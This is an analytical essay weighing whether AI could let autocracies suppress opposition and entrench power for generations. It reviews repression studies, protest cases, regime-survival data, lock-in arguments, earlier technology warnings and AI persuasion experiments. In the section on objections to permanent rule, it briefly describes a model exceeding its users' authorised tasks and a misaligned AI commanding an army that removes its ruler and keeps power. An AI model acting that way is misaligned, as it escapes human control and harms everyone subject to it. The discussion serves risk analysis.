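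Frantz and colleagues looked for a similar effect on protest across the world's dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They combined six expert ratings, covering practices such as monitoring social media and shutting down the internet, into one score for digital repression. They followed each dictatorship over time and found that an increase in the score lowered the risk of protest the following year. They used the previous year's score because a protest can change that year's ratings. Tunisia's score, for example, dropped sharply in 2011 after protesters overthrew its president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali.

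Cambodia shows why the effect of digital repression is hard to isolate. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government blocked Facebook for a time, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, and passed a law giving itself more power over telecommunications companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against demonstrators, and a court dissolved the main opposition party in late 2017. People may have stayed at home more from fear of being shot than from fear of online monitoring.

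Tunisia is a counterexample to the general pattern. Ben Ali's regime had the third-highest average score of any dictatorship in the data, behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters still brought it down. The score also measures much more than AI. A government can raise it by cutting off the internet, which takes no advanced technology.

### Whether repression becomes more targeted

Xu tested the theory of targeted repression on China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that the government introduced in stages. By 2005, about 40 prefectures had finished the first stage, which included population databases and ID tracking, and about 280 finished later. Xu used difference-in-differences to compare how much police spending grew in the two groups. This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the new system, and their trends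 had been similar before 2006.

The comparison suggests that counties in the early group spent 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A second method, which accounts for each county's previous spending, gave 3.6 percent. Xu treats these two estimates as upper and lower bounds, and a third method gave 6.9 percent.

Between 2008 and 2012, 660 counties completed pilot versions of the second stage, which added street cameras. Xu measured political arrests there with a US government database of known political prisoners. The cameras led to about 0.1 more arrests per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties, so the number nearly doubled. That is only about 63 extra known arrests a year across the pilot counties, although the database certainly misses many cases. The gap between the pilot counties and the others had closed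 by 2017. Police may have arrested most of the active dissidents by then, or the dissidents may have learned to hide.

Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-stage system, as the theory predicts, but there was no clear effect on education. After the second stage, counties with cameras had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected from the comparison. Xu also counts weaker growth in grain and cotton production as a sign of lower public investment, but this evidence is less convincing because harvests depend on many other things.

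Xu found that police made more arrests and spent more money, but did not measure whether protests declined. The higher spending complicates the claim that digital tools make repression cheap. Surveillance made each opponent cheaper to find, and local governments responded by paying for more repression. Beraja and colleagues found that police hired fewer new officers a year after buying AI and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. Police may have saved money on patrols only once they had facial recognition, a decade after the first stage of Golden Shield.

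Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships using more digital repression also relied more on torture and imprisonment. This is consistent with Xu's finding on arrests, but not with the hope that surveillance would make dictatorships gentler. Rulers may imprison more people when surveillance helps them identify exactly whom to target.

### How advanced the AI needs to be

Repression may not require very capable AI. Sania and colleagues compared six systems in countries ranging from liberal democracies to closed autocracies, following each from the original idea to its current use. They relied on investigative reporting, audits, procurement notices and official statements.

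| System | User and purpose | What enabled misuse or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence plate cameras | US police, businesses and residents track vehicles | Police gave vague reasons for searches, which made audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | British police look for suspects in crowds | Officers had wide discretion, and procedures varied |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam officials look for welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
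| Lavender | Israel's army identifies suspected militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target, despite a 10 percent error rate |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Police in Xinjiang monitor residents, especially Uyghurs | It combined medical, location, utility and other personal data |
| Sfera | Moscow's metro takes payment by facial recognition | Police used it to find protesters |

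Sania and colleagues found that similar features enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. These features include large combined databases, weak rules and staff who ignored safeguards, none of which depends on advanced or accurate AI. The platform in Xinjiang collected data with advanced computer vision, but simple rules determined whom police detained. By 2022, police had detained 141 Moscow residents after Sfera identified them as protesters, using a system the city had introduced to make paying fares easier.

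This finding means that rulers can already use AI to repress people, so a forecaster should not give premise 4 a low probability just because today's systems make mistakes. It also means that better AI may add less than people expect. North Korea's leaders suppressed opposition for decades before facial recognition existed, and the probability of premise 4 may already be high for any ruler willing to use enough violence.

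Sania and colleagues' comparison did not measure whether any system reduced opposition. It covered only systems with enough public information in English, and it examined features that enable abuse, leaving features that prevent it for later research. The cases also suggest that the type of government still matters. SlimmeCheck was the only system that officials formally shut down. Amsterdam abandoned it after audits found bias, whereas nobody in Xinjiang could have forced the police to abandon theirs.

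Buying a system is also much easier than using it well. A procurement contract shows that a police force paid for facial recognition, but not that its cameras worked or that officers acted on the alerts. If a system flags a petitioner who has booked a train, someone still has to visit them. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how China has merged digital technology with grassroots organisations. A poorer dictatorship could not import those organisations along with the cameras. Until premise 1 is true for police officers as well as analysts, surveillance will depend partly on people who can be lazy, corrupt or sympathetic to the opposition.

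### Protests that surveillance did not prevent

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that strict Covid rules had kept residents from escaping. Protests began in Urumqi, one of the most heavily surveilled cities in the world, and within days spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and to many universities. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper to avoid writing anything the authorities could punish, and some in Shanghai called for President Xi Jinping to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions.

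Surveillance did not deter these protests, but it probably helped the police end them. Officers filled the protest sites within days. Participants reported that police had traced them through their phones, and police detained some of them over the following weeks. The Communist Party's hold on power was never in serious danger. It is unclear how much the protests changed its policy, because the virus was already spreading out of control and the restrictions were damaging the economy.

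Beraja and colleagues studied a different kind of unrest from these protests. They excluded the few national-level events and measured how local weather affected unrest in one prefecture compared with others. Police who have identified the usual local protesters may be poorly prepared when a single event angers millions of people who have never protested before. The results are therefore only weak evidence about how well AI protects a government against a nationwide movement, which is the greater threat to its survival.

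In Nepal, an attempt at digital control helped bring down the government. On 4 September 2025 the government ordered internet providers to block 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because the companies had not registered with the authorities. Young people were already using social media to criticise corruption and the wealth of politicians' children. On 8 September they protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds set fire to the parliament building and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. Protesters debated who should replace him on Discord, a chat platform, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became interim prime minister on 12 September.

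The ban affected almost everyone, including families who used WhatsApp to talk to relatives working abroad. It gave people with no interest in politics the same grievance as the activists, and it was impossible to miss. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations uses the term "dictator's digital dilemma" for the problem that leaders who want to use digital repression must also deal with public backlash and reputational damage. Secret surveillance of a few organisers would have been less likely to provoke a backlash.

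Nepal is only a partial test of premise 4, because Oli led an elected coalition and had nothing like China's surveillance system. The killings probably did more than the ban to turn a protest into an uprising. The case shows that crude censorship can backfire, but it is weak evidence about whether a dictator with capable AI and obedient police would have lost power.

### Why the measured effects may be misleading

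Failures like these are also easier to see than successes. The protests of November 2022 were widely reported, but nobody outside the police knows how many others ended when officers visited an organiser at home. A list of famous uprisings will therefore make surveillance look weaker than it is.

Errors in the data can also make surveillance look more effective than it is. Beraja and colleagues counted unrest from news reports. If surveillance made witnesses afraid to talk to journalists, reported unrest would fall even if actual unrest did not. They found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which are probably censored to different degrees, and their totals were close to those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia. These checks help, but they cannot detect protests that no source reported.

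The Chinese prefectures that finished Golden Shield early won awards from the security ministry for good work, so their police may have been more ambitious than others and might have increased spending after 2005 even without the new system. Xu's evidence on cameras is stronger, because the pilot counties were spread fairly evenly across the country and past political arrests did not predict which counties the government chose.

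Publication bias is another concern, since journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. Given the margin of error in *AI-tocracy*, the estimated cut in the influence of weather due to AI would have to be about 26 percent to be statistically significant. If the true cut were 10 percent, any significant estimate would be at least two and a half times the true figure. There is no sign that Beraja and colleagues hid weaker results, and they reported two main estimates, out of four, that narrowly missed significance. But other researchers may have found no effect in other countries and not published the result, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the published one.

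### From local unrest to permanent control

Every prefecture in the Chinese data had the same national rulers throughout. Comparing prefectures can therefore show that police with more AI faced less unrest in weather that favoured it, but not whether the Communist Party will last longer as a result. Frantz and colleagues compared whole regimes and found that dictatorships with more digital repression lasted slightly longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their data covered less than two decades, in which few regimes fell, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

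Preventing protest would also remove only some of the dangers that rulers face. Protests brought down 23 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, and elections brought down about as many. A dictatorship with a 4 percent chance of falling each year would last 25 years on average. If surveillance prevented every fall through protest or elections and changed nothing else, the yearly chance would drop to about 2.2 percent and the average life would rise to 46 years. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but it is well short of the generations that premise 6 requires.

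A ruler could also use AI against rivals inside the regime. Frantz and colleagues argue that digital tools already help China's leaders monitor lower officials, but their tests concern protest, other forms of repression and how long regimes last, and do not isolate the effect of monitoring insiders. The people who run the surveillance may themselves threaten the ruler. The head of the KGB, who had more information about Soviet citizens than almost anyone else in the country, joined the August 1991 plot against Gorbachev.

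## Whether AI-backed rule could spread and last

Insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds or foreign armies have. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups from within the regime removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16.

However, a dictatorship often outlives its dictator. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. People who would lose their positions in a collapse have good reason to agree quickly on a successor. Regimes are in more danger when their elites split, as the Soviet leadership did in 1991, or when they lose a war, as Argentina's generals did in 1982. A successor may also choose reform, as Juan Carlos did in Spain when he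 helped dismantle the system Franco had picked him to continue.

### How long dictatorships last

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz published the standard dataset on autocratic regimes in 2014, covering 280 of them between 1946 and 2010. In their data, military regimes lasted about 7 years on average, regimes built around one person about 11, and dominant-party regimes about 26. About half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another, so people can live under autocracy for much longer than any one regime lasts.

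A regime that lasts 26 years on average has a yearly risk of falling of about 3.8 percent, if the risk is constant. Its chance of lasting a century would be 2 percent, and its chance of lasting three centuries less than 1 in 100,000. These figures make premise 6, that the resulting rule lasts for generations, look almost impossible.

But the risk differs between regimes. If 90 percent of regimes had a 5 percent yearly risk and the other 10 percent had a 0.5 percent yearly risk, 6.6 percent would reach their hundredth year, compared with about 1 percent if every regime faced the initial average risk of 4.55 percent. Nearly all the survivors would be lower-risk regimes, with a better-than-even chance of lasting another century. The data are not enough to determine how many regimes are lower-risk, because they cover only 65 years and many of the strongest regimes were still in power in 2010.

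Extrapolating from a low risk is just as unreliable. A regime needs a yearly risk below about 0.07 percent to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. Treisman estimates the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States at about that level, but his estimate is not enough to conclude that American democracy will probably still exist in the year 3000.

Some dynasties lasted for many generations without modern technology. The Ottomans ruled for about six centuries, and the Tokugawa shoguns governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. So the mildest form of premise 6 has precedents, although neither government controlled daily life as closely as Stalin's did.

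### Caplan on succession and freer neighbours

Totalitarian regimes have been short-lived. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. He thinks it was mostly luck, though he admits that there are few cases and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one case.

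Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and Caplan sees no serious internal opposition to Hitler once he was dictator. This is a little too strong, since German officers nearly killed Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, when the war was going badly. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their governments were secure while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that these systems ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping turned China towards a market economy.

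Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figure is compatible with this account. The Soviet and Chinese regimes both survived their dictators' deaths, but new leaders made them less brutal.

According to Caplan, the successors became more moderate because neighbouring countries were freer. Senior officials travelled, saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves.

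Tokugawa Japan is a good test of this argument. The shoguns shut out nearly all foreigners from the 1630s and stayed in power for more than two centuries afterwards. American warships that Japan could not match arrived in 1853, and domestic rivals overthrew the government within fifteen years. Isolation eventually failed, but it worked for long enough to count as lock-in. Isolation would probably fail sooner if AI made the outside world advance much faster.

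Caplan's dilemma disappears if there are no freer neighbours. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no better system to compare with their own. He therefore worries more about political unification than about most technologies. He thinks better surveillance would add little to a regime's lifespan, since the later Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose such sceptics, and drugs that extended a dictator's life could postpone the succession indefinitely.

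If he is right, the evidence that police AI reduces local unrest has little bearing on premise 6, because unrest did not end any of these regimes.

Caplan gave probabilities for a world totalitarian government that emerges within the next thousand years and then lasts for at least another thousand.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what Caplan knew when he wrote | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to decide how to use it | 3% |
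| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries changes the estimate 250-fold, far more than the technology does. The figures also imply that Caplan gave world government at most a 20 percent chance. If the risk under world government is 25 percent, any higher chance of unification would by itself contribute more than 5 percent to the total.

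Caplan, an economist, acknowledges that these numbers are guesses, and they cover only totalitarian rule. He notes that ordinary authoritarian regimes have been much more durable, because they can provide a reasonable standard of living and so can allow contact with the outside world. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled for 77 years, longer than the Soviet party did, while millions of Chinese citizens have studied and travelled abroad. A lasting authoritarian order of that kind would satisfy premise 6 without a world government, but Caplan's 5 percent doesn't include it.

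### AI that never needs a successor

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, covers a technology missing from Caplan's list of dangerous ones, an AI that takes over when the ruler dies. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could make succession unnecessary. An institution built on AGI, it claims, could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This is mainly a claim about what would be feasible, and the paper does not argue that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

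The argument that AI-backed rule could last begins with how a ruler's goals are stored. A written constitution leaves gaps, which later judges fill with their own opinions. A digital mind could hold a ruler's goals in much more detail, including how the ruler would have decided new cases. Computers can also copy it exactly.

Errors in storage are easy to correct. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every bit and regularly resets any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has a chance *p* of being wrong at a check, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3*p*². With five copies, it falls to about 10*p*³. For *p* = 1 in a million and a mind of a trillion bits, three copies would leave about three errors at each check, while five would leave about one error in 100,000 checks. More copies make errors rarer still, as long as the faults are independent.

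A regime also needs someone to enforce its goals, and human officials age, change their minds and sometimes defect. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Finnveden and colleagues add that old copies could be brought back to check whether newer ones had drifted from the original goals.

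The remaining premise is that no outsider can destroy the institution. Like Caplan, MacAskill thinks global dominance would help values persist. His reason, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, is that conflict and competition would no longer force change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military power stands behind the institution. The paper is therefore evidence about premise 6 for a regime that other states already cannot contain (premise 5), but it gives no reason to think a regime could reach that position.

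### Objections to permanent rule

Exact copying preserves a set of goals, but an AI must still apply them to situations that nobody foresaw. If it misinterprets a goal, every copy will make the same mistake, so a majority vote among them will not detect it. An AI that keeps learning may come to interpret its goals differently, but one that stops learning will become less competent. Rulers could even forbid any reasoning that might change the AI's values, but new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them, so the ban would lead to stagnation. A world government could perhaps accept this, but a regime with capable rivals could not.

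Rivalry within the ruling group is a more immediate problem, because the group must first agree on whose goals the AI will preserve. Stalin's colleagues arrested Lavrentiy Beria, his former security chief, less than four months after Stalin died, and later had him shot. Rivals would have reason to take greater risks for permanent power than Stalin's colleagues took for the chance to govern for some years. Such rivalry makes lock-in harder to reach, but would do little to shorten it once one person had won.

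Dictators have also been wary of naming strong successors, who may overthrow them. An AI with permanent control of the army would be more dangerous to a dictator than any human successor.

No designer can test a regime against shocks that nobody has thought of. Copies in many places would protect an AI from fires and earthquakes, but not from a flaw that every copy shared. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse below about 1 in 1.4 million. Its founders could not confirm so low a risk by observation. After 50 years without a collapse, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly risk would still be about 6 percent by the rule of three.

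Finnveden and colleagues also assume that engineers can make AI pursue the goals they intend. This assumption does not hold for the most capable systems today. In September 2026, OpenAI could not get GPT-6.1 Astra to stay reliably within the tasks its users had authorised. A misaligned AI in charge of an army might remove the ruler and keep power. Forecasters should count this as a separate danger, because it would end authoritarian rule by humans without freeing anyone. Better alignment would reduce this danger but make it more feasible for a dictator to lock in power, unless developers also trained AI to refuse to help.

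### One leader or several rivals

Large empires existed long before AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that the British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land and people at its peak, and that communist governments ruled about a third of humanity in the mid-1980s. The British Empire and the Soviet bloc both broke up within a few decades. To last longer, an AI-equipped state would need either a lasting lead over other states or a world in which its rivals were autocracies too.

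MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show how a small lead might grow. If two economies both grow at 3 percent a year and one is a year ahead, it stays 3 percent larger forever. But AI might make growth itself accelerate. In their example an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead, so the leader is larger by a factor of

e^((*t*+1)²) / e^(*t*²) = e^(2*t*+1).

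This is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2.

The model assumes that the follower cannot speed up by copying the leader, but technology has usually spread by copying. Growth also cannot accelerate forever. If both economies eventually reached the same ceiling, the follower would catch up, unless the leader had used its temporary advantage to prevent this. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader could buy up scarce minerals, file patents on a huge scale or occupy places that nobody owns, such as the high seas and space. A Forethought podcast discusses a scenario in which SpaceX's Starship rocket gives the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and the United States then tries to keep its rivals out of space. The rivals could fight back, for instance by jamming signals.

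The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a breakthrough in AI might let one nation subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that a nation could keep a monopoly on the technology for long enough. The short lag between the best closed models and the best open ones supports his view so far. His view would be harder to defend if a developer kept its best systems secret while they improved themselves.

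Several AI-equipped autocracies could also dominate the world together, as three do in George Orwell's novel *1984*. Caplan thinks this would be more stable than the twentieth century was, because officials who looked abroad would see only the same misery. Each state would have to keep up with its rivals, but those rivals would be stagnating too. The danger for the rulers is that one state might liberalise and make the others look bad. If each of three states has an independent 1 percent chance of liberalising every year, the chance that none does within a century is about 5 percent, compared with 37 percent for a single state.

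Autocracies also fight one another. Communist Vietnam overthrew the communist Khmer Rouge, and the Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969. AI might help such rivals keep the peace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that countries could build treaties into their automated armies in a way each side could verify. An agreement not to support one another's dissidents would then protect every ruler who signed it.

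AI-backed rule can also spread through trade. Chinese companies that sold facial recognition to the police at home became more likely to export. Foreign governments can buy such tools and remain independent, so this would increase the number of autocracies without putting them under common control.

### What the nuclear monopoly achieved

The closest historical case of a decisive technological lead is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. It lasted four years, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949.

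The atomic bomb helped bring about Japan's surrender in August 1945, along with the Soviet declaration of war. After that, its nuclear monopoly gave the United States little control over its main rival. In 1946 the United States proposed to place the world's nuclear materials under an international agency and to give up its own bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union refused. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade lasted almost a year, and an airlift of food and coal defeated it. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though historians cannot tell whether Stalin ever intended one.

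The atomic bomb was less useful for coercion than its destructive power suggests. The United States had only two bombs at the end of 1945 and about fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Governing a defeated country would also have required soldiers, and American leaders had sent most of theirs home.

The lead was also shorter than Washington expected. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Caplan notes that Stalin made the project the overriding priority of the Soviet economy. Spies supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Soviet engineers copied closely.

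An AI lead could be easier to lose than the American lead in nuclear weapons, but more useful for gaining and keeping power. Thieves could copy a trained AI model in hours, whereas Soviet engineers needed years to produce plutonium even with a stolen bomb design. But capable AI could do some things the bomb could not, such as running an occupied country or finding a rival's submarines, and it might also speed up the leading country's research. The United States was also a democracy tired of war, and it never seriously tried to conquer the world. Its four-year nuclear monopoly shows that being the only country with such a weapon does not automatically produce an empire, but it is much weaker evidence about what Stalin would have done with the same lead.

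### The 80,000 Hours estimate

80,000 Hours defines stable totalitarianism as a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. In its profile, the organisation ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities because "the path to stable totalitarianism involves multiple unlikely steps". A totalitarian regime must emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. The organisation ranks extreme power concentration higher, which is consistent with this reasoning because such concentration need not last for millennia.

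The profile offers a rough calculation for the next century. It gives a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3 percent.

The last factor affects the estimate most and has the least support. It covers defeating opponents at home, gaining a decisive advantage over other countries and making the result permanent. Three steps at 37 percent each would give 5 percent, so the factor can be this low even if a dictator has a fair chance at each step. At 60 percent each, the total risk would be about 1.4 percent. The profile also describes a regime entrenching itself in one large country without dominating the rest. The calculation does not clearly include this route, because the last factor requires an advantage over rivals.

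Caplan's 5 percent allows a thousand years for the regime to emerge, which comes to about 0.5 percent per century if spread evenly. He would probably give the present century less, since he expected a world government to take several centuries to form. The two estimates are therefore close, although Caplan counts only a world government and requires it to last just a thousand years.

80,000 Hours is very unsure of its numbers. It gave a regime that tried to entrench itself a low chance of success, partly because it expects other countries to resist. If governments relaxed because the estimate was low, they would resist less, and the estimate would then be too low.

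## Earlier warnings about technology and political freedom

People have often predicted that a new technology would end or spread political freedom. Most of these predictions had several steps, only some of which came true. People also reacted to the warnings, which makes it hard to tell a false alarm from a danger they averted.

### The garrison state

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell considered whether the world was moving towards states in which "specialists on violence" hold the most power. Bombers could kill civilians far behind the front, so whole populations would live with the danger of war. Governments would then judge everything by what it added to fighting strength. Officers would learn to manage industry and public opinion, and would replace businessmen as the dominant group. Lasswell expected them to abolish legislatures and rival parties,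 hold plebiscites instead of elections, and use war scares to keep people willing to make sacrifices.

The early steps in Lasswell's forecast happened. Nuclear weapons put every major city in danger after 1945, and the superpowers kept huge forces in peacetime. But American voters still chose their presidents, and the Communist Party kept Soviet officers subordinate. Lasswell had named Japan and Germany among the likely first garrison states, but Japan and West Germany became stable democracies after losing World War II.

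Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) argues that domestic resistance kept the United States from becoming a garrison state. Many politicians and businessmen distrusted a strong central government. They held down taxes, blocked compulsory military training for all young men and left most weapons production to private companies. If Friedberg is right, Lasswell identified a real pressure but underestimated how strongly people would resist it.

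Lasswell wrote that the garrison state was "not inevitable" and that a rational person would give a probability to every alternative picture of the future, so it would be unfair to call his forecast simply wrong. However, he gave neither a probability nor a date. He put the hypothesis forward again in 1962, and because it had no deadline, the survival of legislatures over the previous two decades did not clearly count against it.

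### The National Data Center

In 1965 a committee of American economists proposed a national data centre. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), twenty federal agencies then held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes. The centre would make these records compatible so that researchers could study topics such as poverty and employment.

Cornelius Gallagher, who led House of Representatives hearings on the plan, accepted that the planners did not want to compile dossiers on citizens, but he feared what "an innocent statistical center could turn into" as officials added more information about individuals. He also warned about errors in the data and misuse by staff. The planners replied that they wanted only statistics, and a budget official later promised that the centre would hold samples instead of records on everyone. Edgar Dunn,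 one of the planners, admitted that his failure to say more about privacy was "a gigantic oversight".

The warning probably stopped the project. *Americans on File*, a newspaper article from May 1968, reports that the plan had stalled despite five favourable government reports in two years, and calls Gallagher the biggest reason. That August his subcommittee recommended postponing it. The government never built the centre, and the wider controversy led to the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how federal agencies share personal records.

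The prediction that officials would find new uses for linked records has held up well, though it took much longer than people feared. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected SAVE, which checks the immigration status of benefit applicants, to Social Security records that cover most Americans. States can now use SAVE to check entire voter rolls. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan traced the Privacy Act back to the 1960s plan and ruled that the new system violated it. She found that states had cancelled some citizens' registrations because of the system's errors.

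The Supreme Court suspended her decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), so the government can use the system while the case continues. Reichmann reports in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* that the majority thought the government would probably win because of a 1996 law on access to such information. States had already run tens of millions of voter records through the system, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

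The claim that central records lead to tyranny has less support. Denmark set up a central register of its residents in 1968, the same year the American plan stalled, and has remained a strong democracy. The critics in Congress also focused on the state. Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, argue that private companies filled the gap by expanding their own collections of personal data.

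### The hope that the internet would free autocracies

Optimists expected the internet to carry information past censors. Citizens would then organise, dictators would fall and democracy would follow. In 2000 President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. When Iranians protested against a disputed election in 2009, many commentators spoke of a "Twitter revolution", and the US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have interrupted the service.

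Evgeny Morozov attacked this optimism in *The Net Delusion* (2011). He cited an estimate that Iran had fewer than 20,000 registered Twitter accounts just before the election, and described how the authorities used photographs posted online to identify protesters. He argued that rulers could use the internet for propaganda and surveillance, and that online entertainment could distract people from politics. He also argued that American officials had made matters worse by praising social media as a weapon against dictators, because this alerted the dictators to the threat.

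The book appeared in January 2011, the month that Tunisian protesters overthrew Ben Ali. Egypt's government shut off the internet later that month, but the protests continued and President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February. Social media helped people organise in both countries, as the optimists had expected.

But Egypt's army took power in 2013, and Tunisia's president carried out a self-coup in 2021. China's leaders kept control while hundreds of millions of their citizens went online. The internet helped people protest, but governments learned to control it, and removing a dictator did not ensure lasting democracy. A reviewer judging the two sides in late 2011 might have favoured the optimists, but ten years later Morozov looked closer to the truth.

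### The deepfake elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and said AI was amplifying it. Later that month, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1.

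In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections worldwide. They judged that 39 were not meant to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice typed messages for a cloned voice to read aloud. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor.

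Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found that American election misinformation used "cheap fakes", misleading content made without AI, seven times as often as it used AI. One example was a video of Kamala Harris, slowed down to make her seem to slur her words. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI would do little harm of this kind, because it makes false content easier to produce but not to distribute, and because people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe.

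WIRED could list only known cases, so its list would miss a fake that fooled everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the list may have many gaps, although a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period had only 133 entries. They also counted cases, not the number of people who saw or believed them. A few hundred dollars is a small price for one video, but at that price a separate message to each of a million voters would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

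The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, used a stricter method in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), counting only content that had gone viral. It found 16 cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, with no clear sign that they had affected the results. It also found other harms, including confusion about whether real content was genuine.

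*Generative Propaganda* (2025) explains the shortage of deceptive fakes differently. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to reduce the legal and reputational risks. If that is the main reason, the warnings may have helped to prevent the harm, because public alarm and new laws made deception riskier. The warnings are less likely to have mattered if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that deepfakes would have had little effect anyway.

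The most disrupted election of 2024 was in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential vote in December. Its ruling mentioned AI, but the intelligence reports the government released mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared payments.

### AI that argues better than experts

Most of the 2024 warnings concerned fake recordings and images. A chatbot can instead answer each voter's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots do this in four experiments, which included almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. The study was first released in June 2026 by a team mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

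In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. A control group had a non-political chat with an AI. The table shows how much more each type of persuader shifted people's ratings than the control chat did.

| Persuader | Average effect, in points |
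|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for a £1,000 prize. They lost even after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

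The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing falsehoods.

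In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

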